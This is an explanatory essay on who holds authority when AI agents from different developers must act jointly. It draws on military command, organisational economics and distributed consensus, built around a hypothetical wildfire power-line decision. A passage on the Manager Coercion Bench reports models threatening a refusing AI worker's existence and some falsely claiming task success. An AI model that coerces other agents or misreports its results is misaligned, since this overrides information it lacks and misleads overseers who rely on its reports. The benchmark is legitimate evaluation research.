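# Single command or consensus: who decides when AI systems from different developers act together

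## The problem and the kinds of authority involved

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal over several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser, a payment account or a remote switch. Most of the agents that companies have recently begun to deploy have a large language model at their centre. Other software turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and the cycle of planning, acting and observing repeats until the task is over. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) treat this loop as the defining feature of an agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department. Self-driving cars and rule-based automation also have this loop, without a language model.

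Authority is fairly simple when one company built all the agents in a group, since it can rewrite any of them. It is harder when different companies built the agents and one decision must hold for all, as when they are attached to the same power line, which must be either live or dead. Such a group might have a controller, meaning one person, organisation or system entitled to give binding orders to every member. It might instead vote, pass the lead between members by a fixed rule, or let each member act for itself. Comparing these arrangements requires knowing what "authority" covers, which is rarely a single thing.

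Each agent has a developer, the company that built it; an operator, the organisation that runs it and can change or stop it; and a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. One company can fill all three roles. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results.

Anthropic has written down how such roles should affect the behaviour of its Claude models. Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals, who include Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude (operators), and users. An agent that negotiates for somebody else is not a principal, so its instructions carry no such weight. When one instance of Claude orchestrates others, it acts as their operator or user, and it should treat whatever they send back as information rather than orders. These are one developer's rules, but under rules like these an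 outside agent has no authority until somebody confers it.

### Hiring, sharing a task, sharing a space

Agents from different companies can end up working together when one delegates part of a task to another. A coordinating agent built by company X takes a user's request and hands part of it to an agent from company Y, which calls on an agent from company Z. Srinivasan, writing on legal liability in 2026, points out that the coordinating agent picks the other agents while the task is running. No human chose the combination, and a business may not know which agents worked on its behalf.

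When one agent delegates to another, authority at least runs in one direction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from merely splitting up a task, because whoever delegates also hands over authority and assigns responsibility for the outcome. Problems arise when the chain of delegation is long. The paper uses a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. If X's agent slightly misstates what the user wanted, and the agents of Y and Z comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter, the error reaches the end of the chain uncorrected.

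Systems can also share a task as peers, where none has hired another. Reid and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, a freely available open-source agent. Its contributors write much of its code with competing companies' coding agents, which work in parallel on the same files. The project's rules and human maintainers decide what goes in, and without them no agent would have authority over another.

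AI systems may also operate in the same environment with no common task. Pricing agents on an online marketplace react to one another's prices many times a day. Energy-trading agents each use a transmission line's capacity for their own purposes, and their combined use can exceed what the line can carry even when each agent's choices are reasonable. In such cases, people may not notice the need for a joint decision until a failure is close.

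In consultations with a selection of companies in 2026, Reid and colleagues found that businesses rarely connect agents to one another deliberately, and that when they do, the connection is mostly a one-way hand-off inside one company. Even in the showcase example of agent-to-agent trade, an agent from the firm Pactum negotiates for the retailer Walmart with people representing the suppliers. The sample was small and the market is changing quickly, so these findings describe an early stage and are a poor guide to how the market will develop.

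### What different developers change

The most obvious change is that the agents no longer have a common owner. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, so it can impose any rule and settle disputes between agents by order. Under federated governance, several organisations accept a common framework and each gives up unilateral control over the whole system, so disputes are settled by agreement or by a mediating platform. Open environments have no common framework, so a dispute may never be resolved.

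A company cannot inspect the design, configuration or current state of another company's agent, and it cannot see the other company's logs unless someone has built shared ones. So when an agent refuses an order, a controller who cannot see why has trouble telling whether the agent is faulty or has a good reason.

Each operator also writes its own instructions in its own vocabulary. When two systems exchange a field labelled "authorised", one may use it to mean that a person has approved the action and the other that the software has passed a check. Each then acts correctly by its own definition, and neither reports an error. Separate updates make this worse, because two systems that worked together in a joint test may no longer do so after one developer changes its model, and the other developer may have no way of knowing.

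The members may also have conflicting interests. Even if they all want the task to succeed, they may disagree over who bears the burden, which gives each a motive to overstate its own need or urgency. Reid and colleagues report that agents have bargained in bad faith in simulated trading, though simulations are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real use. Tomašev and colleagues note laboratory cases in which models hid their aims, but think that most current agents arguably pursue no hidden agenda against their users. They expect that to change once agents act for many different people and firms whose objectives the other side doesn't know.

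Systems from different developers are not necessarily independent of each other. Two companies may have built on the same underlying model without either knowing it. Their systems could then make the same mistake at the same time, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right than it seemed.

### A power line in a wildfire

In a hypothetical wildfire at the edge of a town, Company A's drones map the fire for the fire service. Company B's software routes traffic for the city and times the signals along the only evacuation road. Company C's software opens and closes switches on the local grid for the electricity utility. Each company builds and runs its system, so it is both developer and operator. The fire service, the city and the utility are the principals.

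The drones report that flames will reach a power line in 90 seconds. If the line is live when it falls, it may start a second fire beside the road. But cutting the power would also turn off the traffic signals, which could stall the evacuation. Once C's software opens the switch, the line stays dead until a crew inspects it, so nobody can cut the power briefly as a test. The 90 seconds are the decision window, the time between noticing a problem and the last moment when acting still helps.

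A's drones show the fire but not the queue of cars. B's software tracks the queue but has no data on the state of the line. C's software can open the switch but has neither set of data. The utility would probably be blamed for a fire that its line started, and the city for people stuck at dead signals. If nobody acts, the line stays live, so failing to decide has the same effect as an order to leave it on.

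On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune (2025) reported, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in front of dark signals or in the middle of intersections. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car can ask the company for confirmation first. The cars sent more requests than Waymo could handle, Smart Cities Dive reported from the company's statement, and Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park. Waymo said its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the possibility that hundreds of cars could freeze during an earthquake, flood or fire.

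The outage shows that a failure on the grid can cause a failure on the roads within minutes, and that a check which works for one car may fail when many cars request it at once. But the outage was easier to handle than the wildfire, because one company ran all the cars and could send them the same instruction. In the wildfire, nobody can do that for A, B and C.

### Six rights

"Being in charge" of the power line consists of several rights, and different parties can hold them.

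| Right | What the holder may do | A possible holder in the wildfire |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Fix what the group is trying to achieve and what comes first when aims conflict | The county government, which ranked lives on the road above property before the fire season |
| Propose | Put a particular action before the group | A's system, which detects the danger first |
| Order | Bind a member to carry out an action | The fire officer in command at the scene |
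| Veto | Prevent a decision before it takes effect | The city, acting through B's system |
| Stop | Halt an action already under way | The utility, for its own switches |
| Reassign | Move a member to another task or place, or split it up | Company A, for its drones |

Under this distribution of authority, A's system can propose the cut but has no power to make it happen. The fire officer can order it unless the city objects. The county has the most influence on the outcome, although it takes no part during the 90 seconds.

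Small differences between the rights have large effects. The holder of a veto over cutting the line can in practice keep it live by objecting until the time is up, so a veto is not purely protective. The right to stop is useful only against actions that take time, so its holder could call back a drone but could do nothing about a switch that has already opened. The right to reassign matters if the officer wants half of the drones to leave the fire and film the junctions for B's software, because permission to direct the mapping doesn't obviously include that.

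Holders can also lend a right with limits. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) turns the idea of delegation in contract law into rules that access-control software can check. A grant can apply only in stated circumstances, expire at a set time, limit how many times the recipient may pass it on, or require approval from several principals, say two out of three. For example, the utility might allow the fire officer to order this one switch open, today only, when the drones report flames within a stated distance, but not to pass that permission to a contractor. Whether approval by two out of three principals is a good test depends on what consensus rules guarantee.

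The paper focuses on access to resources because it is easier to constrain what an agent can reach than everything it might do. In the wildfire example, the resource is the switch. A fire officer can have every right to order the cut but lack the means to carry it out, because the order depends on C's software accepting the message.

### NATO's degrees of command

Military alliances have had to work out in detail how one party can direct forces that belong to another. NATO's top-level doctrine, *AJP-01*, sets out degrees of authority that differ in what the holder may do with a unit.

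Full command is the authority to issue orders on every aspect of operations and administration. It exists only within a nation's own armed services, and no NATO commander has it over the forces that nations assign. Operational command lets a commander assign missions, deploy units, reassign forces and pass lower degrees of authority down, but leaves administration with the nation. Operational control is narrower. The commander may direct forces to accomplish specific missions or tasks, usually within limits of function, time or location, and may not give parts of a unit separate employment. Tactical control is the detailed and usually local direction of movements needed for a task. (Between the last two lies tactical command, the authority to assign tasks within a mission that somebody higher has set.)

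Company A would have full command of its drones, so it could update their software, withdraw them or scrap them. With operational command, the fire service could send them anywhere in the district and split the fleet between the fire and the road. With operational control, it could direct the mapping of this fire on this day but would have to keep the fleet together. A ground crew with tactical control could tell a drone to circle a particular ridge. Of the six rights, operational control includes the right to give orders within a task but little of the right to reassign.

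States that lend forces keep full command of them. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) puts national ownership of military means at the centre of the alliance. Each nation sets the conditions of the transfer, and the people it sends remain under its own administrative rules and discipline. A government answers to its own voters and courts for what its soldiers do and what happens to them, and it can hardly do so after handing them over entirely. There are also practical reasons for keeping full command. A contingent often depends on its own supply, and the parts of a multinational unit depend on one another, so a commander who broke up the unit might be left with parts that don't work.

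The limits probably make the lending possible. Company C would not let a rival or the fire service rewrite its switching software, but it might well let the fire service open one switch under stated conditions, which is enough for the power line.

The arrangement has drawbacks that also apply to AI systems. Nations attach caveats to their forces, and NATO warns that the commander receiving those forces has to know the caveats when planning. An AI system's caveats may be in instructions that no outsider can read, so the fire officer could discover only in the 60th second that C's software won't darken a road with traffic on it. No NATO commander can delegate more authority than he or she received, and that rule also suits chains of agents. But NATO transfers authority in writing before an operation, and 90 seconds is too short for that, so any authority the fire officer is to have over the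 switch must exist before the fire.

The comparison with soldiers fails in one respect. A state both trains its soldiers and commands them, but a language-model agent's developer can retrain the model while a different company, the operator, writes its instructions and can shut it off. Full command may therefore already be split between two companies before either lends the agent to anyone else.

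### Unity of command and unity of effort

Unity of command means that one designated commander has the authority to direct all forces towards the agreed objective. NATO treats it as fundamental, and a commander would normally have at least operational control over all the forces in the area. Where unity of command is not possible, for instance with civilian agencies, the parties aim for unity of effort instead. They keep their own chains of command and align their actions through a common purpose and clear arrangements for coordination. The commander then has to negotiate with some of the participants instead of directing them.

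There is a good deal of room between having no relations and having a common commander. NATO distinguishes six levels at which organisations can interact:

- coexistence, where they know of one another and do not interact;
- consultation, where they exchange advice and decide separately;
- deconfliction, where they coordinate decisions so as to keep out of each other's way, and act separately;
- coordination, where they share information and take some decisions together;
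- cooperation, where they may have a shared process for deciding and give up no authority;
- coalition, where they hand a defined part of their authority to a single body.

Coalition is the only level that involves a controller. In the years before the fire, A, B and C operated at the level of coexistence. Because of the power line, they have 90 seconds to settle on a different level.

Suppose the three systems had been set up in advance to cooperate, by putting lives on the evacuation road first and exchanging data. That would remove much of the danger, since C's software would at least have data on the fire and the queue. But it would not settle whether to cut or wait if A's wind forecast favoured cutting and B's traffic forecast favoured waiting. Two systems with the same goal can disagree about the facts, or about how much risk the goal permits.

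NATO has a role for such situations, the coordinating authority, whose holder can require the parties to consult but cannot compel them to agree. If they don't agree, the holder refers the matter to a higher authority. NATO's unity of effort is therefore often backed by a hierarchy that can settle disagreements. The fire service, the city and the utility, by contrast, may have no common superior, or none that anyone could reach in time.

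Unity of command would break the tie. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible actions call for a steeper authority gradient, meaning a larger gap in standing between whoever gives the orders and whoever carries them out. But they also report that in aviation and medicine a steep gradient keeps subordinates from voicing doubts, and they suspect that agents trained to follow instructions may be just as reluctant. In the wildfire, B's software would have to raise the doubt that matters most, the one about the cars.

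Only C's software can open the switch, so if the three companies neither name a controller nor agree on another rule, the outcome depends on what C programmed the software to do when others disagree.

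## The argument for one designated controller

Few people would want the outcome of the wildfire to depend on what C's engineers happened to program. The obvious remedy is to name a controller in advance, and the case for doing so has four premises:

1. Systems that act on a shared resource without coordinating do harm.
2. Agreement between them can take longer than the decision window.
3. One controller can know enough to decide well.
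4. The members will obey it.

The conclusion is that the group needs one controller. But even if all four premises are true, they show only that a controller would help. A group needs one only if nothing else would work in time. Supporters sometimes add that a single controller makes it clear afterward who is to blame, which is a separate claim.

### Harm and delay

Uncoordinated action would be dangerous in the wildfire. C's software might open the switch as the flames approach while B's software is sending more cars towards signals that are about to go dark. Each system would be acting sensibly on its own data. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that a group of safe agents isn't necessarily safe, even when one organisation controls all of them. It predicts that coordination problems will multiply when different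 organisations control them.

But people often share resources without a controller. When a traffic signal fails, drivers treat the intersection as a four-way stop and adjust to one another. This works because each driver can wait a few seconds and correct a mistake, which nobody can do with the power line. So the premise about harm holds for decisions with one shared outcome that is hard to undo, but it is much weaker for shared resources in general.

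Computers can exchange votes in a fraction of a second, so communication adds little delay. But A's and B's systems may still disagree after exchanging their forecasts, and if the city and the utility each want a person to approve the decision, finding those people could use up most of the 90 seconds. A controller can end the disagreement by choosing.

The companies could instead have agreed on a rule before the fire, but it would have settled only the cases it covered. For example, if the rule was that C's software cuts the power whenever flames are near and the road is clear, somebody would still have to decide what to do when flames are near and the road is half full.

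### Foch at Doullens

The Allied armies in France fought the first three and a half years of the First World War under separate national commanders. In February 1917 the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, backed a plan to put the British army under French command without telling his senior generals. They threatened to resign, the two governments weakened the plan, and the resulting mistrust set back unified command by a year.

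On 21 March 1918 a German offensive broke into the British part of the front. Douglas Haig, the British commander, asked his French counterpart, Philippe Pétain, for 20 more divisions. Pétain refused because he feared that the main attack would fall on his own army. Both commanders soon prepared to fall back in ways that protected their own forces. Each had a reason for doing so, but if both had retreated far enough, a gap would have opened between the armies and let the Germans through.

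The two governments met at Doullens on 26 March and charged the French general Ferdinand Foch with coordinating both armies. The national commanders had to give him information but did not have to obey him, so he had little more than what NATO now calls coordinating authority. An aide to the French prime minister complained that coordination did not mean command and that Haig could still debate Foch's orders. The governments therefore went further at Beauvais a week later, and on 14 April, according to the reference entry *Abbeville Conference*, they made Foch commander-in-chief of the Allied armies in France.

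The Beauvais text, reproduced in *Ferdinand Foch's Appointment as Allied Supreme Commander, 3 April 1918*, gave Foch strategic direction of military operations and "all the powers necessary" to make coordination effective. But the British, French and American commanders kept tactical direction of their own forces "to the fullest extent", and each could appeal to his government if he thought Foch had put his army in danger. At a meeting in May, Lloyd George called this a very important reservation, according to a record in the U.S. State Department's diplomatic papers. Italy's prime minister accepted the Beauvais terms only for Italian troops in France, and agreed to coordination on the looser Doullens model for Italy's own front.

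The episode supports the premise about obedience, with conditions. Haig had threatened to resign in 1917 rather than carry out a plan that politicians presented to him without warning. A year later he accepted a French superior, when his army was in danger and the governments had agreed on the appointment openly. The limits on Foch's powers presumably helped too. Even so, Foch wrote in April that subordinates didn't know what powers he had and that this was causing delays, so he asked for a title. C's software would similarly need a record of who may order the cut and a way to check that an order came from that person.

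An appeal is practical in a campaign that lasts for weeks, though the Beauvais terms didn't settle whether a commander had to obey while his government considered the matter. When there are only 90 seconds to act, an appeal that suspends the order would amount to a veto. The city would therefore have to negotiate its protections before the fire season, or complain and claim compensation afterwards.

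It is hard to judge how much the appointment contributed to victory in November, because American troops were arriving in large numbers and Germany was running short of men and supplies. But the Allies, who had resisted the idea for years, took five days from the start of the offensive to name a coordinator and another eight to give him real powers. A group of AI systems with 90 seconds to act can't wait until the emergency to appoint its controller.

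### What a controller can know

Foch had a staff and several days in which to form a view. The fire officer may have time to read one message.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate look for a project to carry out. Each can put effort into learning what the projects would yield. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because a blind choice among the others could be much worse. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she can expect a gain of

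E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where B is the value to her of the best project and α measures how well his favourite serves her, up to a maximum of 1. The second half of the formula covers the cases in which she signs and he decides.

Suppose the fire officer has a one in five chance of working out the situation in time, and A's system has a nine in ten chance. The officer then makes an informed choice in 20% of cases. In another 72% (0.8 × 0.9), only A's system has worked it out, and the officer approves whatever it proposes. The officer is formally in control, but a drone company's software, which has no data on the cars, makes most of the decisions.

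Urgency makes this worse. In another version of the model, the superior investigates only after she receives a proposal, and delay reduces her benefit. Aghion and Tirole show that the less time there is, the less she checks and the more likely she is to rubber-stamp the proposal. Having many subordinates has a similar effect, because she can learn less about each one's work. The premise about knowledge is therefore weakest when the premise about delay is strongest.

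A software controller might escape some of this, since it could read the data from A, B and C at once. Pooling the data would certainly be better than relying on the drones alone. But the software would still depend on B for the length of the queue and could do little in 90 seconds to find out whether B's estimate was wrong. (Whether orchestrators built on language models actually outperform groups of equals is a matter for experiment.)

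Close control also has a drawback in the model. A subordinate who expects the superior to overrule him puts less effort into finding things out. If their interests differ enough, he may also withhold information that would help her check his work. With AI systems, the companies make most of this effort. B has less reason to pay for better traffic cameras if the fire officer usually ignores its forecasts.

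Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can step in afterwards, with some loss. This compromise, like the right to stop, would suit the drones but not the switch.

### Whether coordination needs a controller

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a group that needs more coordination doesn't necessarily need more central control.

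Their model is of a firm with two divisions. Each manager knows the conditions in his own market and not those in the other. A product design, say, should suit the local market but also resemble the other division's design, to save costs. The first division's loss is

(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where d₁ and d₂ are the two designs, θ₁ is the ideal design for the first market, and δ is the importance of coordination. The second division's loss has the same form. Each manager gives a weight of λ to his own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's, with λ between one half (impartial) and 1 (wholly selfish). Headquarters cares about the total. Nobody can verify what the managers report, and nobody can promise in advance how to use the reports. The paper compares a firm in which both managers report to headquarters, which then chooses both designs, with one in which they talk to each other and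 each chooses his own.

The result comes from the managers' incentives to exaggerate. Suppose a wholly selfish manager's ideal design is 10 and everyone expects his colleague's to be 0. If δ is 1 and headquarters believes him, it compromises and sets his design at 6. By the paper's formulas, he would therefore like headquarters to believe his ideal was 15. If δ rises to 4, headquarters compromises more, and he would like it to believe 18. When the managers decide separately, he wants his colleague to believe 30 if δ is 1, but only 22.5 if δ is 4, because the colleague is then more willing to match him anyway. Listeners allow for the exaggeration, so a manager can convey only a rough range, which is wider the more he wants to exaggerate.

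Managers therefore always tell headquarters at least as much as they tell each other, but the difference shrinks as coordination becomes more important. Headquarters is better at matching the two designs, while the managers are better at fitting each design to its market. If λ is below 17/28, or about 0.61, the managers do better on their own no matter how important coordination is. Headquarters does better only when the managers are fairly selfish and coordination matters a lot.

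Alonso and colleagues give General Motors and the oil company BP as examples of successful decentralisation. Both companies rewarded managers for the success of the whole firm as well as their own unit. A, B and C have no common employer to do that, so λ is probably close to 1 for each. Alonso and colleagues also note that the owners of one firm have more ways to align its managers than the owners of independent firms do. For rival developers, then, the model tends to support a controller when coordination matters a lot.

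That case is stronger when one side acts first. Once C's software has opened the switch, B's software has to adapt to dead signals. In the model, a manager who moves first does what suits him because he knows the other will have to adjust, and the second manager exaggerates more to influence him. With any bias at all, headquarters then does better than the managers if coordination is important enough. For a given importance of coordination, though, it still does worse if the managers are close enough to impartial.

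The model leaves out several features of the wildfire. Its headquarters is impartial and never breaks down, and its firm has no deadline. Unlike the model's designs, which can fall halfway between two ideals, a power line must be either live or off. Drone video can also verify some of A's reports, which leaves A less room to exaggerate. The paper therefore refutes the general claim that vital coordination requires a controller, but it doesn't show that A, B and C could do without one. It also points to an alternative in which the utility and the city agree to share the cost of both a fire and a crash at dead signals. Each would then have more reason to give the other's problem its proper weight.

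### A controller that fails

A group that relies on one controller stops working when that controller fails. Aircraft makers have long faced this problem, because a control surface on a wing or tail can follow only one command at a time.

The Airbus A330 has three primary flight control computers and two secondary ones. One primary computer, the master, calculates the commands and sends them to the others to carry out. Each computer has two channels that calculate separately, one to command and one to monitor. If their results differ by too much for too long, the computer withdraws and the next in a fixed order takes over without an election.

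On the Boeing 777, three primary flight computers calculate the same command in parallel, exchange results and select the middle value. If the results are 2, 3 and 25 degrees, the plane uses 3, and the faulty 25 has no effect even if nothing has detected the fault yet.

Airbus's arrangement depends on detecting the failure, so a master whose two channels make the same error stays in command. Boeing's can tolerate one wrong value without any diagnosis, but it needs three computers to calculate the same quantity, and if two of them err in the same direction, the middle value is also wrong. In both aircraft the surface receives one command, but only in Airbus's does it come from a single computer in charge. Boeing's design shows that a group can produce a single command without having a master.

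If three companies' drones estimated when the wildfire would reach the line, taking the middle value would help. It would be a poor way to choose between A, B and C, because their disagreement comes partly from having different data. A and C might outvote B because only B's software had detected the queue.

A ranked list of successors would work better. The fire officer might come first, then a deputy, then the utility's control room. C's software would need a set time to wait for each, perhaps 15 seconds, and a rule for what to do if nobody answered. It would also have to reject late orders from an officer whose radio had failed and then recovered. Otherwise, it could receive contradictory commands from two people who both believed they were in charge.

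### A controller that takes sides

A controller that works perfectly may still favour its own side. If A's system had command, it might rely too heavily on A's forecasts or send a competitor's drones into the worst smoke. Alonso and colleagues find that giving both decisions to one of the two divisions is worse than letting the managers decide in turn. Their case for central control therefore depends on an impartial headquarters and doesn't extend to putting one of the rivals in charge. Foch was a French general commanding British and American armies, so it is easy to see why their governments wanted a right of appeal.

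Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), of the research group Compassion in Machine Learning, built the Manager Coercion Bench to test how language models treat a subordinate that won't cooperate. A model works at a fictional analytics company and needs another AI worker, Atlas, to complete one step of an office task. Atlas always politely declines. The model can then send another message, report the task as complete or report it as failed. The researchers don't tell the model to pressure Atlas, but they rate the pressure in its messages on a nine-level scale that runs from rewording the request to threatening Atlas's existence.

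Each of the six models had 30 conversations per set-up, with at most 12 turns each. In the standard set-up, the model was a coordinator with no stated authority over Atlas. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 1 of 60. When the model couldn't see the ladder, calling it a manager instead of a peer raised the number of conversations with such threats from 109 to 166 out of 240 for the four non-Anthropic models.

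Grok and Gemini also lied about the result. With no option to report failure, each claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations. When the researchers added that option, the number fell to 0 for Grok and 1 for Gemini.

Some of the threats may have been close to repeating a fact, because the scenario stated that Atlas would be decommissioned if it failed. DeepSeek's written reasoning showed that it recognised the test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager. It tended to make threats in those conversations, so suspicion of a test may have encouraged the threats. The benchmark can't show whether pressure works, because Atlas never gives in. The team has since tested newer models.

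The benchmark provides little evidence about whether models favour others from their own developer. Atlas was Claude Haiku 4.5 in nearly all the conversations, and the two Claude managers were never tested with a subordinate from another company. They might show the same restraint towards any model, or some of it might be leniency towards one from their own company.

The main worry for this argument is that a member may have a good reason to refuse. If C's software declines to darken a road full of cars, a controller that responds with threats is ignoring information it lacks. If it then reports the line as dead, it could send a ground crew towards a live cable. The results for Grok and Gemini suggest that making "the order failed" an acceptable answer is an easy precaution against false reports, though it had no effect on the threats.

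### One controller per decision

The argument establishes the need for one final decision-maker only when several members share an outcome that is hard to reverse, their interests differ, and there is no time to settle a disagreement. The members need to know beforehand who will decide, what the limits are, and who comes next if that party does not respond. Having the final decision on that outcome does not give the same party the final decision on anything else.

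There are two good reasons to limit what the controller decides. Each additional decision leaves the fire officer less time to understand the others, so the officer approves more of them without understanding them. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, managers also do better making their own decisions when the need for coordination is small enough, however selfish they are. The fire officer could therefore have the final say on cutting the power, while company A decides how to rotate its drones' batteries and the city times the signals across town.

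The controller for a decision can be software as well as a person. If the companies agree that C's software will cut the power when flames are within a stated distance and the road is clear, that software is the controller for that one case. The fire officer would be the controller for the cases that the rule doesn't cover.

Dividing authority by decision requires agreement on where one decision ends and another begins. At Beauvais, the British general Henry Wilson objected that nobody knew exactly where strategy stopped, and Foch answered that the French did. On the evacuation road, the utility's decision to cut the power also affects the city's decision about signal timing, because the cut turns off the signals. When one choice settles another within the same decision window, giving both to the same controller is safer. The fire officer would have authority over the switch and that road's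 signals for 90 seconds, and the city would get its signals back when the power returned.

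## What consensus means and what it guarantees

The three companies could also do without a controller and let their systems decide together. People tend to call this consensus, a word that covers several rules that give different results. A proposal binds the group once enough members accept it, and the number required is called the quorum. Unless the quorum is stated in advance, the members may disagree about whether they have made a decision.

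### Four voting rules

Unanimity requires every member to agree, so each has a veto. A supermajority is a fixed share above one half, such as two-thirds, and a simple majority is anything over one half. Under the silence procedure, which is common in diplomacy, somebody circulates a proposal with a deadline, and it passes unless a member objects by then.

In a group of five, a simple majority is three votes, a two-thirds supermajority is four and unanimity is five. Among A, B and C, a simple majority and a two-thirds supermajority both require two votes, so the companies would be choosing between requiring two votes and requiring all three.

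Under the silence procedure, as under unanimity, one objection blocks a proposal, but a missing answer counts as consent instead of blocking it. Suppose A's system proposes cutting the power and allows 20 seconds for objections. If B's network link has failed, the proposal passes and the signals go dark, even though B's software had data showing that the road was full. Under unanimity, the same failed link would keep the line live until the flames reached it. Which rule is safer depends on whether acting wrongly or wrongly failing to act would do more harm.

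Every rule also needs a default for when no proposal reaches the quorum. The power line stays live by default, so under a unanimity rule one objection is enough to keep it on. If C's software were set to open the switch unless everyone agreed to keep the line live, one objection would be enough to cut the power.

### Agreement, validity and termination

Computer scientists have studied since about 1980 how machines can decide together when some of them fail. A typical case is a database spread over several computers, all of which must record a transaction or all discard it. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, list the three properties that a correct procedure, or protocol, must have:

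- agreement: no two correct members decide differently;
- validity: whatever a correct member decides, some correct member proposed it;
- termination: every correct member eventually decides.

A correct member is one that follows the protocol and doesn't fail. A group can easily have any two of the three properties, agreement, validity and termination. If A, B and C each act on their own forecasts, they have validity and termination but no agreement. If their engineers program all three to leave the line live whatever happens, they have agreement and termination, but validity fails when all three propose the cut. If they never decide anything, they have agreement and validity but no termination, because they can't contradict one another or adopt something that nobody proposed.

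The guarantees are weaker than their names suggest. Termination, a form of liveness, means that the group eventually decides, which could be an hour after the fire has passed. Validity doesn't require a good decision. Ruan and colleagues point out that the classical protocols let a group commit to any value a member proposed. If all three systems propose waiting, a protocol that commits them to waiting has worked correctly, even if waiting is a disaster.

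### Why three members cannot tolerate one liar

A member that crashes stops, whereas a Byzantine member may behave in any way, including telling different things to different members. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors. If the messages are unsigned, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so a group of n members can tolerate f Byzantine members only if n is at least 3f + 1.

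The reason is easiest to see with three members. Suppose A's system sends "cut" or "wait" to the other two. On "cut", C's software opens the switch and B's software holds the cars back from the junctions. If B and C both work properly, they must act on the same decision, because otherwise the signals could go dark while B is sending more cars towards them. And if A works properly, any other system that works properly must do what A sent. To guard against lies, B and C tell each other what they heard from A. Three situations can then arise:

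| Faulty system | A tells B | A tells C | B tells C that A said | C tells B that A said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | cut | cut | wait | cut |
| A | wait | cut | wait | cut |
| C | wait | wait | wait | cut |

C's software receives "cut" from A and a claim from B that A said "wait", whether A or B is faulty. If B is faulty, C must follow A and cut. Since C can't tell the difference, it will also cut when A is faulty. B's software also can't tell a faulty A from a faulty C. If C is faulty, B must follow A and wait, so B will also wait when A is faulty. When A is faulty, C therefore cuts the power while B keeps the cars moving, although both have worked correctly. More rounds of messages don't help, because the faulty system can keep its false claims consistent.

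Now suppose the county adds a fourth system, D. A sends its decision to B, C and D, each of them passes on what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three reports it then holds. If A works properly and D is faulty, B and C each have two true reports and at most one false one, so both follow A's decision. If A is faulty, it may send "cut" to B and C and "wait" to D. But B, C and D all accurately pass on what they received, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same decision.

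The result for three members extends to larger groups. A group of at most 3f members can be split into three blocs of no more than f members each. All the faulty members could be in the same bloc, which puts the blocs in the position of A, B and C. Tolerating one Byzantine member therefore takes at least four members, tolerating two takes seven, and tolerating three takes ten. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, add that the members need at least f + 1 rounds of messages, which for four members means the original message and one round of reports. They also stress that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable protocol exists, and that language-model agents that are simply told to agree can fail even when the theorem's conditions are met.

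The three companies in the wildfire therefore fail the condition. Engineers generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a faulty one until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that they could not. The Boeing 777's middle-value rule masks a wrong value if all three computers receive that same value. But suppose two of them calculate 2 and 3 degrees, and the faulty one sends 0 to the first and 25 to the second. The first then picks 2 and the second picks 3.

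### What signatures change

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether somebody has altered it. If A's system signs its messages, B's software can't forge a "wait" from A. If A sends contradictory orders, B and C can exchange the signed originals, which prove that A is faulty. Both can then fall back on an action agreed in advance.

According to Pease and colleagues, 2f + 1 members are enough to tolerate f faulty ones if messages are signed, so three members can tolerate one. Lamport and colleagues show that unforgeable messages let the loyal generals agree on one general's order however many traitors there are. But if the members are voting on what to do, the faulty ones must still be a minority, or they could outvote the rest.

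Signatures would therefore solve the problem for A, B and C, as long as messages arrive by a known deadline. Suppose there is no such deadline, and a faulty A signs "cut" for C and "wait" for B while the link between B and C is slow. Neither B nor C can wait indefinitely to compare orders, because the other may have crashed. Each has only the order A signed for it, so C cuts and B waits.

When delays are uncertain, the group needs four members again even with signatures, and three of the four must approve a decision. Any two sets of three share at least two members. At most one of those two is faulty, so at least one works properly and will not approve contradictory decisions. For this reason, protocols that tolerate Byzantine members usually require more than two-thirds of the votes.

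A signature proves who sent a message but not that its contents are true. If A's drones misjudge the wind, their forecast will be wrong even though it is correctly signed.

### The Fischer, Lynch and Paterson result

A group can fail to reach a decision even if no member sends false information. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no protocol with fixed rules can guarantee a decision if one member may stop without warning and there is no limit on how long messages take. This holds even if every message to a working member eventually arrives intact. The members have no shared clock and cannot detect that another has stopped, so they cannot tell a stopped member from a slow one.

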